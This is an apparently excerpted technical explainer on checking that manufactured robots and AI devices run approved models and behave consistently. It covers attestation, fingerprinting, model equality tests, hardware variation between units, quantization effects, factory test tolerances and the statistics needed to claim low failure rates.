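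Secure boot can itself have a unit fault. A station might fail to switch it on, or might leave a test key from development in place. A robot with this fault runs approved files normally, so an ordinary functional test won't find it. The factory can find it by giving each robot two files, one unsigned and one signed with the test key, and confirming that the robot starts neither.

Remote attestation gives a server evidence of what a device is running, which is useful once the robot has left the factory. As the robot starts, each stage hashes the next piece of software before running it and adds the result to a register in a security chip:

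$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{file}))$$

Here *H* is the hash function, *R* is the register's value, and the double bar joins two numbers end to end. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every file in the sequence. The server then sends the robot a random number. The security chip signs the register's value together with that number, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the register with the value expected for the approved files. The random number prevents a robot from replaying an answer it gave before someone changed its software.

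This works only if the factory records each robot's serial number with the public key of its security chip, and the designers include the weights in the sequence. Even then, the register shows only what the robot loaded at startup, and it would not change if someone later altered the program in memory.

### Software identification numbers in cars

Cars may carry a simpler form of identification. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers systems that help a driver steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the manufacturer to give the relevant software an identifier, called the R171SWIN.

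The number represents information about the software that affects the characteristics covered by the approval, so it needn't change when the manufacturer updates the music player. The approval document contains the number and explains how to read it from the car. An inspector might do this by plugging a reader into the diagnostic port.

The manufacturer can also keep the number off the vehicle, but must then declare to the approval authority which software versions, of the whole vehicle or of individual control units, belong to which approvals. The approval document explains how to read those versions. An inspector reads them from the vehicle and uses the declaration to find the matching approval.

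Unlike a hash, the identification number is assigned by the manufacturer. Section 10 of the regulation doesn't require the manufacturer to calculate it from the files, so a car with one damaged weight could still display the right number. An annex requires a control unit's identification to change when new software alters the unit's function as far as the regulation is concerned. That seems to leave room for judgement about a retrained model that does the same job slightly differently. A manufacturer could remove much of the doubt by linking each number to a signed manifest.

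The rules are still changing. In September 2026 a UNECE working party adopted amendments to two related regulations, Nos 155 and 156, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The amendments concern software identification and software updates. No 156 is the main regulation for the legal approval of updates.

### Sensitive-sample fingerprinting

Sometimes an inspector can't reach a model's files, because the device is sealed or the model runs on another company's server. Asking the server for a hash doesn't solve this, because a dishonest operator could supply the hash of the original model while running a different one (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018, *VerIDeep*). The inspector can instead send the model inputs and examine its outputs.

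Ordinary inputs are poor at this because most small changes to the weights leave most answers the same. He and colleagues instead look for inputs whose outputs depend strongly on the weights. Consider a model that multiplies its input *x* by a single weight, and suppose the weight changes from 0.500 to 0.501. With an input of 1, the output changes by 0.001, which rounding might hide. With an input of 200, it changes by 0.2. For a real model *f* with weights *W*, the sensitivity of an input is

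$$S(x) = \left\| \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\|^2$$

The sensitivity score *S* is the sum of the squares of the rates at which each output changes with each weight. The model's owner starts with an ordinary image and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase *S*, stopping before the image looks strange. The owner then records the original model's answers to a few such images, which become reference inputs (stored inputs with known correct outputs). If a unit gives a different answer to any of them, its model has been changed.

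One image is often not enough to detect a change to the model. A model contains many small calculating elements called neurons, and if an image leaves a neuron inactive, small changes to the weights that carry its output do not affect the answer. For this reason, He and colleagues generated 100 images and picked a few that together activated as many neurons as possible. In one example, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, so those images would still miss some small changes.

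The table shows how often they detected three kinds of change when the model returned only its top answer.

| Images used | Face recognition with a hidden trigger | Traffic sign model that misreads stop signs | Image model compressed from 32 to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 87.7% | 50.3% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 99.97% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.99% | 95.2% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |

Testing with two ordinary images detected the altered traffic sign model only 10.6% of the time. Compression was the hardest change to detect, and it took ten images to detect it more than 99.9% of the time. When the model returned its top three answers instead of one, a single image was enough to detect each of the three changes every time.

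The method produced no false alarms because the models were deterministic. But it can't distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, so the owner has to make a new set of images after every release.

Later work suggests that these detection rates don't carry over well to other models and changes. In *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) compared five fingerprinting methods on nine combinations of model and dataset, making 270 altered models through retraining, hidden triggers, flipped bits, compression and other changes. They measured how much more often the label changed on a specially made input than on an ordinary image. For sensitive-sample fingerprinting, the average difference was only 5.9 percentage points. In one of the 2018 traffic sign tests, a single sensitive image had detected the change 97.9% of the time and an ordinary image less than 5%.

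The two studies measure slightly different things, because He and colleagues selected their images for coverage and tested fewer kinds of change. The gap is still too large for a manufacturer to rely on the 2018 figures without testing its own model.

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDBF*, describe a newer method that places inputs near a decision boundary, where two answers almost tie, at points where the scores change steeply. They claim better sensitivity and efficiency than earlier methods that use only the top answer. In the comparison by Hoque and colleagues, the method had an advantage of 42.3 percentage points over ordinary images, the highest of the five. But Hoque and colleagues also found that a dishonest operator can often recognise such inputs and treat them differently. This matters much less for a manufacturer testing its own robots than for a remote service.

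Language models need a different test design because their answers can vary even when nothing has changed. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, search for prompts to which the original model almost always gives the same next word, but whose next-word probabilities would shift if the weights changed slightly. They send each prompt up to 100 times. The test raises an alarm if an unexpected word appears too early or if the proportions of the expected words don't fit. It allows for a change of temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are.

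Across five language models, a check using one prompt detected a light form of retraining called LoRA 32% to 64% of the time. With five prompts, which required up to 500 queries, the detection rate was 97.8% to 99.99%. The false alarm rate on unchanged models was at most 1.52% with one prompt and 0.54% with five.

The improvement in both detection and false alarms with five prompts is surprising. If an alarm on any one of the five counted as a detection, false alarms could not become rarer. If a majority had to agree, detection would not rise so sharply from such a low starting point, at least if the results were independent. Pooling all the answers in a single test could improve both rates, but anyone adopting the method should first confirm the false alarm rate on an unchanged model. Preparation is also slow, as making 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours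 on two Nvidia H20 processors.

### Model equality testing

Model equality testing is a statistical test of whether two collections of answers came from the same model. It needs only the answers, whereas fingerprinting requires the original weights to make the special inputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed the test for remote language models in *Model Equality Testing*. The reference answers can come from published weights or from the same service at an earlier date, so a toy company could save answers on the day it approves its toy and test a month later whether the server still runs the same model.

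The tester sends the same prompts to both, many times each, and compares the answers position by position. Suppose pairs of reference answers have the same word in 6 of 50 positions on average, and so do pairs of answers from the service. If both come from the same model, a reference answer and a service answer should also match in about 6 positions. If they match in only 4, the distance is 6 + 6 − 2 × 4 = 4. In general,

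$$\text{distance} = \overline{k}(P,P) + \overline{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\overline{k}(P,Q)$$

where *P* is the reference, *Q* is the service and *k̄* is the average number of matches between two answers. This measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy. Chance alone makes the measured distance differ from zero, so the tester repeatedly splits reference answers into two groups to see what distances chance produces. The test raises an alarm if the real distance is larger than nearly all of those. It can miss a model that uses each word equally often in each position but combines the words differently.

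Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each side, or 250 answers per side. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compression and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median success rate of 77.4%. It detected a move from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers much less often. When the service swapped in a completely different model, the test almost always detected the change, though the detection rate was about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

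They then tested 31 commercial services running four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every service from Together AI passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company and that no provider saw the results before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that a later test was much less successful, detecting compression of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate, 5% detection is no better than raising alarms at random. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model, including at Together AI, because providers run models with different software. A toy company that compares its server with published weights could therefore get an alarm even though the server runs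 the right model. Comparing the server's answers with its own earlier ones avoids some of these false alarms, as long as the operator hasn't changed the surrounding software.

An alarm also doesn't show that the answers have become worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance and the difference in accuracy on a set of programming problems. The company has to test what a changed toy says to learn whether it is still safe to sell.

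## Why the same model can act differently on different units

Two robots can carry identical, approved files and still behave differently. The model's input comes from a camera, a chip does its arithmetic, and motors turn its output into movement, and these parts always differ at least slightly between robots. A difference large enough to matter is a unit fault, so routine inspection can often find it.

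### Lenses, sensors and mounting

If a robot's camera points 0.5 degrees to one side of where the software assumes, the model may still recognise a chair perfectly well, but the software will put the chair in the wrong place. For an object at distance *d*, the sideways error is

$$e = d \tan(0.5^\circ) \approx 0.0087\,d$$

or about 9 centimetres at 10 metres and 44 centimetres at 50 metres. In a home this is probably harmless, because the error shrinks to less than a centimetre by the time the robot is a metre from the chair. On a road, 44 centimetres can determine whether a cyclist appears to be inside or outside the car's path.

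The same half-degree can cause a much larger error if the camera tilts up or down. Some systems with a single camera judge distance by how far below the horizon an object touches the ground. For a camera 30 centimetres above the floor, a chair leg 3 metres away is 5.7 degrees below the horizon. The tilt changes that angle to 5.2 or 6.2 degrees, depending on its direction, and the software calculates a distance of 3.29 or 2.76 metres. For a car camera 1.3 metres above a flat road, the same tilt would make the software calculate a distance of about 75 or 37 metres to an object 50 metres away.

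A robot can correct some faults as it moves, but usually only if its camera is reliable. *SEAR* (2026) tested control programs that locate an object again before each movement. Their success rate fell from 94.4% to 66.0% under simulated hardware faults. The programs compensated for faults they could observe, but failed when the camera moved.

Each camera sensor also has its own pattern of slight differences in how its pixels respond to light. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026) found that this pattern survives the heavy image processing in modern phones, so it can help investigators work out which phone of a given model took a picture. The pattern is so faint that it would rarely change a model's decision, but dust behind the lens or poor focus is a more serious problem.

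### Image processing

Software between the sensor and the model adjusts colour, brightness and sharpness, removes noise and often compresses the picture. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026), a paper on measuring the cloudiness of water from phone photos, lists all of these steps as possible reasons why phones give different results. It concludes that testing on the phone used for training does not show how well the method will work on another phone.

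The most detailed measurements are older, from the 2020 paper *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues mounted five phones of different makes in front of a computer screen in a darkened room. Each phone photographed the same pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks, and one unchanged model classified the photos. The model's accuracy was similar for every phone's photos, between 59% and 64%. But for 14% to 17% of the pictures, it classified at least one phone's photo correctly and at least one other's incorrectly.

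The team then tested the possible causes separately. When they converted the same raw photos with two different programs, the model gave one right and one wrong answer for 14% of them. Saving the photos in four file formats led to both right and wrong answers for almost 10%. When five phones ran the model on identical stored files, this happened for only 0.64%. That remaining difference seemed to come from two phones decoding JPEG files differently, because it disappeared when the team used PNG files.

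Five makes of phone differ more from one another than five robots from one production line do, so a robot factory should expect less variation between units, unless it changes a part. Cidon and colleagues cite reports that phones sold as the same model can contain different image processors. Similarly, if a robot manufacturer runs short of one camera module and buys another, some robots in a batch may process images differently from the rest.

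### Reduced precision and the order of arithmetic

Training software commonly stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Manufacturers often convert the model to 8-bit integers (INT8), which allow only 256 values, to save memory and power. If the available values are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.5137 becomes 0.51. The conversion program typically sets the spacing after running some sample inputs through the model.

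In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public models with four widely used programs and compared the converted models' decisions with those of the originals. All 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision gave the same decisions as the original on every input, but the INT8 conversions did not.

| Model | Conversion program | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
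|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet 50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ResNet 50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| DeiT tiny | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| MobileNetV3 | LiteRT | 10.68% | −2.76 |
| EfficientNet B0 | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

An accuracy test would catch the EfficientNet conversion immediately but could easily miss the ResNet ones. With ONNX Runtime, 114 of 7,854 images went from right to wrong and 102 went from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. Roughly 100 other images went from one wrong answer to another.

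If every robot gets the same converted file, the whole batch shares these changes. Robots differ when the manufacturer converts the model more than once, such as for a second factory. Rane found that two ONNX Runtime conversions of ResNet 50, made with the same settings but different sample images, disagreed on 3.44% of decisions. Rane ran the phone software on ordinary computer processors, so the rates on real devices could be higher or lower.

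Two chips running identical model files may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) looked for this effect on four Raspberry Pi boards, which are small, cheap computers. When all four boards used the same type of calculation routines, a small 32-bit model gave bit-for-bit identical outputs for 1,000 images. Switching one board to different routines changed the output for every image, although the model still chose the same label each time. An INT8 version of the model gave identical outputs under both sets of routines.

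*Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) reports that the 32-bit version of a model made the same decisions on all the embedded and automotive chips tested. The INT8 version agreed on all 1,000 images when two chips used the same integer routines, but on only 958 to 965 when the routines differed. This is probably because routines can differ in how they round sums back to 8 bits or cut off large intermediate values, even though integer addition itself is exact.

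A factory can't assume that a robot uses the routines its engineers selected. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that one version of the software accepted a request for faster routines, then ran the standard ones without reporting an error. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) describes similar behaviour on a Pixel 8a phone, where sessions meant for the accelerator either failed to start or ran entirely on the main processor. If a driver fails to load on one robot in a thousand, that robot may do different arithmetic from the others with no visible sign.

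Language models are especially sensitive to small rounding differences because each token (a word or part of a word) depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can change the rest of the answer. In *The Integer Alibi* (2026), differences in the last digit changed 4.7% of a model's choices of the next token, almost always where two choices had nearly equal scores. Some differences are much larger than rounding. *Inference performance evaluation for LLMs on edge devices* (2025) reports that models had almost ten times the perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) on a Xiaomi phone's graphics processor as on its main processor. A talking toy with that fault might produce nonsense.

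### Chips that compute wrong results

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip gives a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error. The best evidence comes from data centres, where a company can compare very large numbers of chips. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5,000 in every million chips at Google have a manufacturing defect that the chip maker's tests missed, compared with the 100 to 500 that the industry expects. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms.

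Meta's figure is similar, at about one machine in 1,000, according to the summary in *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) says that Alibaba has also reported the problem, and that it affects AI accelerators as well as ordinary processors.

If the rate of one in 1,000 also applied to home robots, about ten robots in the example batch of 10,000 would have such a chip. The true number could be quite different, because data-centre chips are usually larger and run under heavier loads.

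Finding those ten would be hard. When Google tested processors already known to corrupt data, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours. If the errors came at a steady rate, a ten-hour test that checked every calculation would have less than a 1% chance of catching a typical faulty chip. Google had the advantage that it could keep checking its machines after installation. For one type of server, a few days of testing before use found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, crash records and other warning signs revealed 49%, and checks in users' software caught the remaining 10%.

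A faulty bit doesn't necessarily affect what a model does. Angione, Appello and colleagues (2022) simulated faults by forcing single bits in an image model's weights to stay at 0 or 1 (*Test, Reliability and Functional Safety Trends for Automotive System-on-Chip*). About 90% of these faults had no effect on the measured result, about 6% had a small effect and 3.9% had a serious one. Nearly all the serious faults involved the highest bit in the part of the number that sets its size. Forcing that bit to 1 turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A real chip that sometimes multiplies wrongly may follow a different pattern, but the simulation shows why a model can give correct answers on a defective chip for a long time.

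### Motors and joints

Some of the largest differences between supposedly identical robots come from how they move. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared two Franka Research 3 arms, one built in 2022 and one in 2024, using the same controller and settings. The researchers recorded a movement on one arm and replayed the commands on both. The average position error was 6.3 millimetres on the arm used for the recording and 32.6 on the other.

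They also trained a model on 50 demonstrations of the original arm lifting a box onto a desk. It succeeded in 98% of attempts on that arm and 18% on the other.

An arm typically moves a little less than its controller commands, and the shortfall depends on wear, manufacturing differences and cable tension. If a joint completes only 95% of each step, ten commands to move 2 centimetres will move it 19 centimetres instead of 20. A model trained on one arm learns commands that suit that arm's shortfall. Lee and colleagues therefore trained a second model to predict movements instead of commands, and used a simple formula to convert each movement into commands for a particular arm. Fitting the formula took about a minute of random movements, and the software kept adjusting it during use. The second model succeeded in 84% of attempts on the unfamiliar arm, which suggests that the difference in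 movement caused most of the original drop.

The fall from 98% to 18% comes from two arms and one task, so it isn't a typical figure for a production line. But *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a very different machine, a small robot that plays video games by moving a joystick. In all six games, models trained on one robot scored worse on an identically built one. In *Pong*, the model moved the paddle towards the ball but kept missing by a small margin.

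Both teams trained on a single robot, which makes a model more likely to depend on that robot's quirks. A manufacturer can train on many robots and test on others. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) drew on 96 robots and tested each model on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 60 attempts per robot on each task. This is a good way to check whether a model depends on particular robots, but two robots provide little evidence about the worst one in a batch of 10,000.

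Controller settings and wear can also affect how a unit behaves. When Lee and colleagues raised one controller setting by 50%, the original model's success rate fell from 98% to zero because the arm reached past the box every time. Javed and colleagues replaced the plastic gears in their first motors with metal ones because the plastic gears wore out after extended use.

### Replaying reference inputs

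A factory needs several checks to cover the whole path from the scene to the movement.

| Possible fault | Stored reference inputs | Physical target | Chip self-test | Recorded movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lens, sensor or mounting | No | Yes | No | No |
| Image processing | Usually not | Yes | No | No |
| Wrong conversion or calculation routines | Yes | Sometimes | No | No |
| Defective processor or memory | Sometimes | Rarely | Often | Rarely |
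| Motors or joints | No | No | No | Yes |

The station replays reference inputs by sending stored images directly to the model inside the robot and comparing its outputs with stored ones. The stored outputs should come from an approved robot running the same converted file. If they came from the original 32-bit model, every robot would show differences caused by INT8 conversion, and a faulty one would be harder to spot.

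The choice of test images strongly affects how many changed answers a check finds. Rane selected the 200 images with the smallest margin, meaning the gap between the model's two highest scores, because a slight disturbance is most likely to change the answer on these. An INT8 version of ResNet 50 changed the answer on 51 of these images, but on only 10 of 200 random images. The low-margin set flagged all 40 versions of the image models that changed at least 0.5% of decisions, while a random set of 200 flagged 95% of them. The low-margin set also raised no false alarms on exact conversions.

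A factory could use the same method to detect a robot running the wrong routines. The method can't detect a crooked camera, because the stored images bypass the camera. It may also miss a chip that makes one mistake a month. Repeating the images throughout burn-in, while the chip is hot, gives such a fault more chances to appear, but the earlier calculation for a ten-hour test still applies.

### Setting a tolerance

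The factory can set the tolerance to zero if all robots have the same chip, files and routines and the model is deterministic. The four Raspberry Pi boards matched to the last bit, so under those conditions any difference is a reason to stop the unit. The factory needs a wider tolerance if it uses two versions of a chip, or if the routines don't always add numbers in the same order.

Engineers can measure the normal spread by running the reference inputs on a few dozen good robots of each hardware version. The limit has to be wide enough for those robots to pass, but narrow enough to protect the decision. If no score moves by more than ε, the gap between the top two scores can shrink by at most 2ε. The top answer therefore can't change as long as

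$$s_1 - s_2 > 2\varepsilon$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the top two scores on the approved robot. In one of Rane's examples, the original model gave a photo a score of 0.14 for golden retriever and 0.12 for cocker spaniel. The gap is 0.02, so any tolerance below 0.01 would guarantee the answer. An INT8 version gave cocker spaniel 0.16, a shift of 0.04, and changed the answer. The guarantee holds only for the images tested.

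False rejects add up over many scores, as they do over many end-of-line tests. If the scores are normally distributed and each robot must pass on 200 independent ones, a limit of three standard deviations fails about 42% of good robots, while a limit of five fails about one in 9,000.

A wide limit can also hide real faults. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) tested a set of tolerance checks by adding errors to calculation routines. Routines with any of four kinds of error passed every check, and the paper retracted an earlier claim that the checks could determine whether two routines were interchangeable. A robot factory can test its limits in the same way, by loading a damaged model or the wrong routines onto a spare robot and checking that the station rejects it.

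For models that draw boxes around objects, the station also needs a rule for what counts as the same output. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found that the outputs of such models matched less well after compilation than those of other models, partly because the software put tied results in a different order. Two robots might detect the same chair and table but list them in a different order. The station should therefore match the boxes by position and allow a difference of a few pixels, but still fail a robot that misses an object.

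### Showing the camera a physical target

A physical target tests the lens, mounting, image processing and model together. The station might place a chair or a printed scene at a known distance under fixed lights, then check both the model's answer and the calculated position. At 2 metres, a camera that is off by 0.5 degrees misplaces the target by about 1.7 centimetres, so the station has to measure position to within a few millimetres.

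The tolerance can't be zero in a live-camera test, even for a single camera. Cidon and colleagues took two photos of a water bottle seconds apart without touching the phone, and the model labelled one of them "bubble". The station can average the scores from several pictures and compare the average with the range for good robots. It also helps to use a target that the approved model recognises by a comfortable margin. Low-margin images are useful for replay because the input is identical every time, but with a live camera, ordinary noise would make good robots fail.

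A target at 2 metres won't reveal a lens that is out of focus at 10 metres, and bright, even lighting can hide a sensor that is unusually noisy in the dark. If the station's lamp faded, the scores of all robots would drift together, so the station needs a reference robot, like the reference car in a car plant.

### Testing the chip and the motors

A memory test writes patterns of zeros and ones to every cell and reads them back, which finds cells that are stuck at one value. A processor test applies stored patterns to the chip's internal circuits and compares the responses with the correct ones. Mitra and colleagues describe a version that keeps the patterns in cheap external memory, so the chip can test itself again after it leaves the factory. Amazon, Intel and Nvidia have built products based on this idea.

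These tests can still miss defects that appear only at a certain combination of temperature, voltage and clock speed, because testing every combination would take too long. Chip makers often consider more than a few minutes of testing per chip impractical. Some defects also develop after testing. Of the chips that Google sent back for detailed analysis, 29% failed tests that they had previously passed.

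For the motors, the station can use the experiment by Lee and colleagues almost unchanged, replaying a recorded movement and measuring how far the arm ends up from the correct position. Engineers can set the error limit by deliberately adding errors on a test robot and finding the point at which the model starts to fail its tasks. The robot should also carry a realistic load during the test. When Lee and colleagues increased the weight of the box from 90 to 530 grams, the original model's success rate fell to zero because the arm could grip the box but not lift it. A robot with a weak motor could pass an empty-handed test and still be unable to lift a much lighter box.

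## Testing learned behaviour before release

Each check on an individual robot compares it with an approved one. The manufacturer therefore has to find out before production starts how often the model itself fails, and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

Engineers test learned behaviour once for each version of the model, because all the robots share its weights. It makes sense to test on robots with cameras and motors from both ends of the normal range, but the result applies to the model version, so a retrained model has to be tested again.

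### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the manufacturer wants to claim that the robot mistakes a glass door for an open passage less than once in 5,000 encounters. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent encounters without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The test has to be long enough that a model with a rate of 1 in 5,000 would probably make at least one mistake. If *C* is the required confidence, the engineers set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms gives

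$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot makes mistakes at a rate below 1 in 5,000 takes 14,978 door encounters without a mistake. At one minute per door, one robot would need a little over ten days. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a good approximation of the number of encounters needed for 95% confidence, in this case 15,000.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
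|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 11,512 | 14,978 | 23,024 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.3 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |

The 95% means that a model whose failure rate is at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run. It is not the probability that the model is good enough.

Good models can also fail the test. A model that errs once in 50,000 encounters, a tenth of the rate the claim allows, would fail about 26% of the time. The engineers can reduce this risk by allowing one mistake in a longer test of about 23,700 encounters, which the same model would fail about 8% of the time. They have to choose which test to use beforehand, because if they extend the test only after seeing a mistake, their real confidence is lower than the figure they report.

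### When the formula holds

The trials have to come from the real operating conditions. Suppose the robot only makes mistakes when a low sun is behind the glass, which happens in 1% of encounters, and that it gets 2% of those wrong, or 1 in 5,000 overall. The robot could pass a million trials in a laboratory with the blinds down, but fail once in 500 encounters in a house where low sun accounts for 10% of them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make the same point about software in general, noting that the same operating system can be much less reliable at one site than at another.

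The trials also have to be independent. If the model always fails at one glass door in 5,000 and never at the others, a test of 300 approaches to each of 50 doors gives 15,000 trials but has only a 1% chance of including a door where the model fails.

An observer also has to score each trial correctly. If the observer misses half of the mistakes, the test needs about 30,000 encounters to support the same claim.

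Finally, the model must not change during the test or act differently because it is being tested. Suppose the robot hits a door on encounter 9,000, the engineers retrain the model, and the new version completes the remaining 6,000 without a mistake. The first 9,000 encounters tested a different model, so only the last 6,000 count, and they support a claim of about 1 in 2,000. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and they see no remedy except running the repaired version for a long time.

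### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Testing a home robot in 15,000 encounters is quite manageable. But at an error rate of 1 in 5,000, the example batch would still misjudge about two doors a day. To claim fewer than one error a year across the whole batch, the manufacturer would need about 11 million encounters without a mistake. That would take one robot 21 years, or a hundred robots about two and a half months.

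Aircraft software has to meet far stricter limits. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The requirement is more reasonable than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

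Butler and Finelli used data from a real program to test whether engineers could repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the trend. The program's chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, it would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Faults that show up often are found early, so the ones that remain are increasingly rare. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

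If an observer knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is 50:50. A thousand hours without a failure is therefore good evidence about the next thousand hours but very poor evidence about the next million.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate at that level to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years to observe.

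Testing is much more practical for less serious outcomes. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to compare injury rates. The argument limits what testing can show about rare disasters, but testing can still reveal many ordinary faults.

### Using evidence from before the test

A manufacturer usually knows more about its product than how many trials it has completed without a failure. For example, the engineers may have checked a simple emergency brake by conventional methods. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the RAND calculation argues that nobody would develop a car without plenty of such precautions, so a calculation that ignores them is unrealistic.

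Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious way to count this knowledge. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target *ε*. The method then looks for the least favourable assumptions that fit this belief. For a test without failures, it puts all the remaining doubt at the limit *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The required number of trials becomes

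$$n = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{C(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)}$$

If the assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident, it rises to 476 million. For the home robot, with a target of 1 in 500,000 and the same limit of 1 in 5,000, about 3,800 encounters are needed at 90% confidence and about 26,000 at 10%.

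The answer depends heavily on whether the 90% is justified. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a company that starts with no opinion about its development method and then succeeds in all of its first *n* projects should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). To reach 90%, it needs eight earlier products that all met the target. Few robot manufacturers have eight comparable products, and most would struggle to show that even one reached 1 in 500,000.

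A backup system gives more confidence, but only if it fails in different situations. Suppose the robot also has an ultrasonic sensor that misses one glass door in 1,000. If its failures are independent of the model's, both will miss the same door once in 5 million encounters. Engineers can then test the parts separately, with about 15,000 trials without a miss for the model and 3,000 for the sensor, instead of about 15 million for the two together. But if the sensor misses half of the doors that the model misses, perhaps because both work poorly at steep angles, both will miss one door in 10,000. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Engineers should therefore test the backup on the doors that the model misses.

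### Simulation

A simulator can present 15,000 doors in an afternoon and put a low sun behind any of them. By 2020, Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven over 20 million miles on the road and over 10 billion in simulation, according to Zhao and colleagues (2020). Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing can help with systems that rarely receive an input. If a system received one input a month and a computer could test each in a tenth of a second, testing to their aircraft target would take 16 days. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

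Testing a robot in simulation works only if the simulated glass doors cause the same mistakes as real ones. Suppose the robot's model makes a mistake once in 5,000 encounters with real doors, and a tenth of those mistakes come from fingerprints on the glass, which the simulator doesn't draw. Engineers could remove every mistake that appears in simulation and still ship a robot that fails once in 50,000 encounters, and more testing in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem.

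The engineers can check the simulator by recreating real encounters in it and comparing the results. If the robot behaves the same way in all of 300 pairs, they can be 95% confident that simulation and reality disagree in less than 1% of cases. That is good evidence that the simulator can help find faults, but 1% is 50 times the failure rate they want to measure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, find that engineers still lack rigorous methods for measuring how realistic a simulation is and working out what that implies about risk.

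### Scenario tests aimed at hard cases

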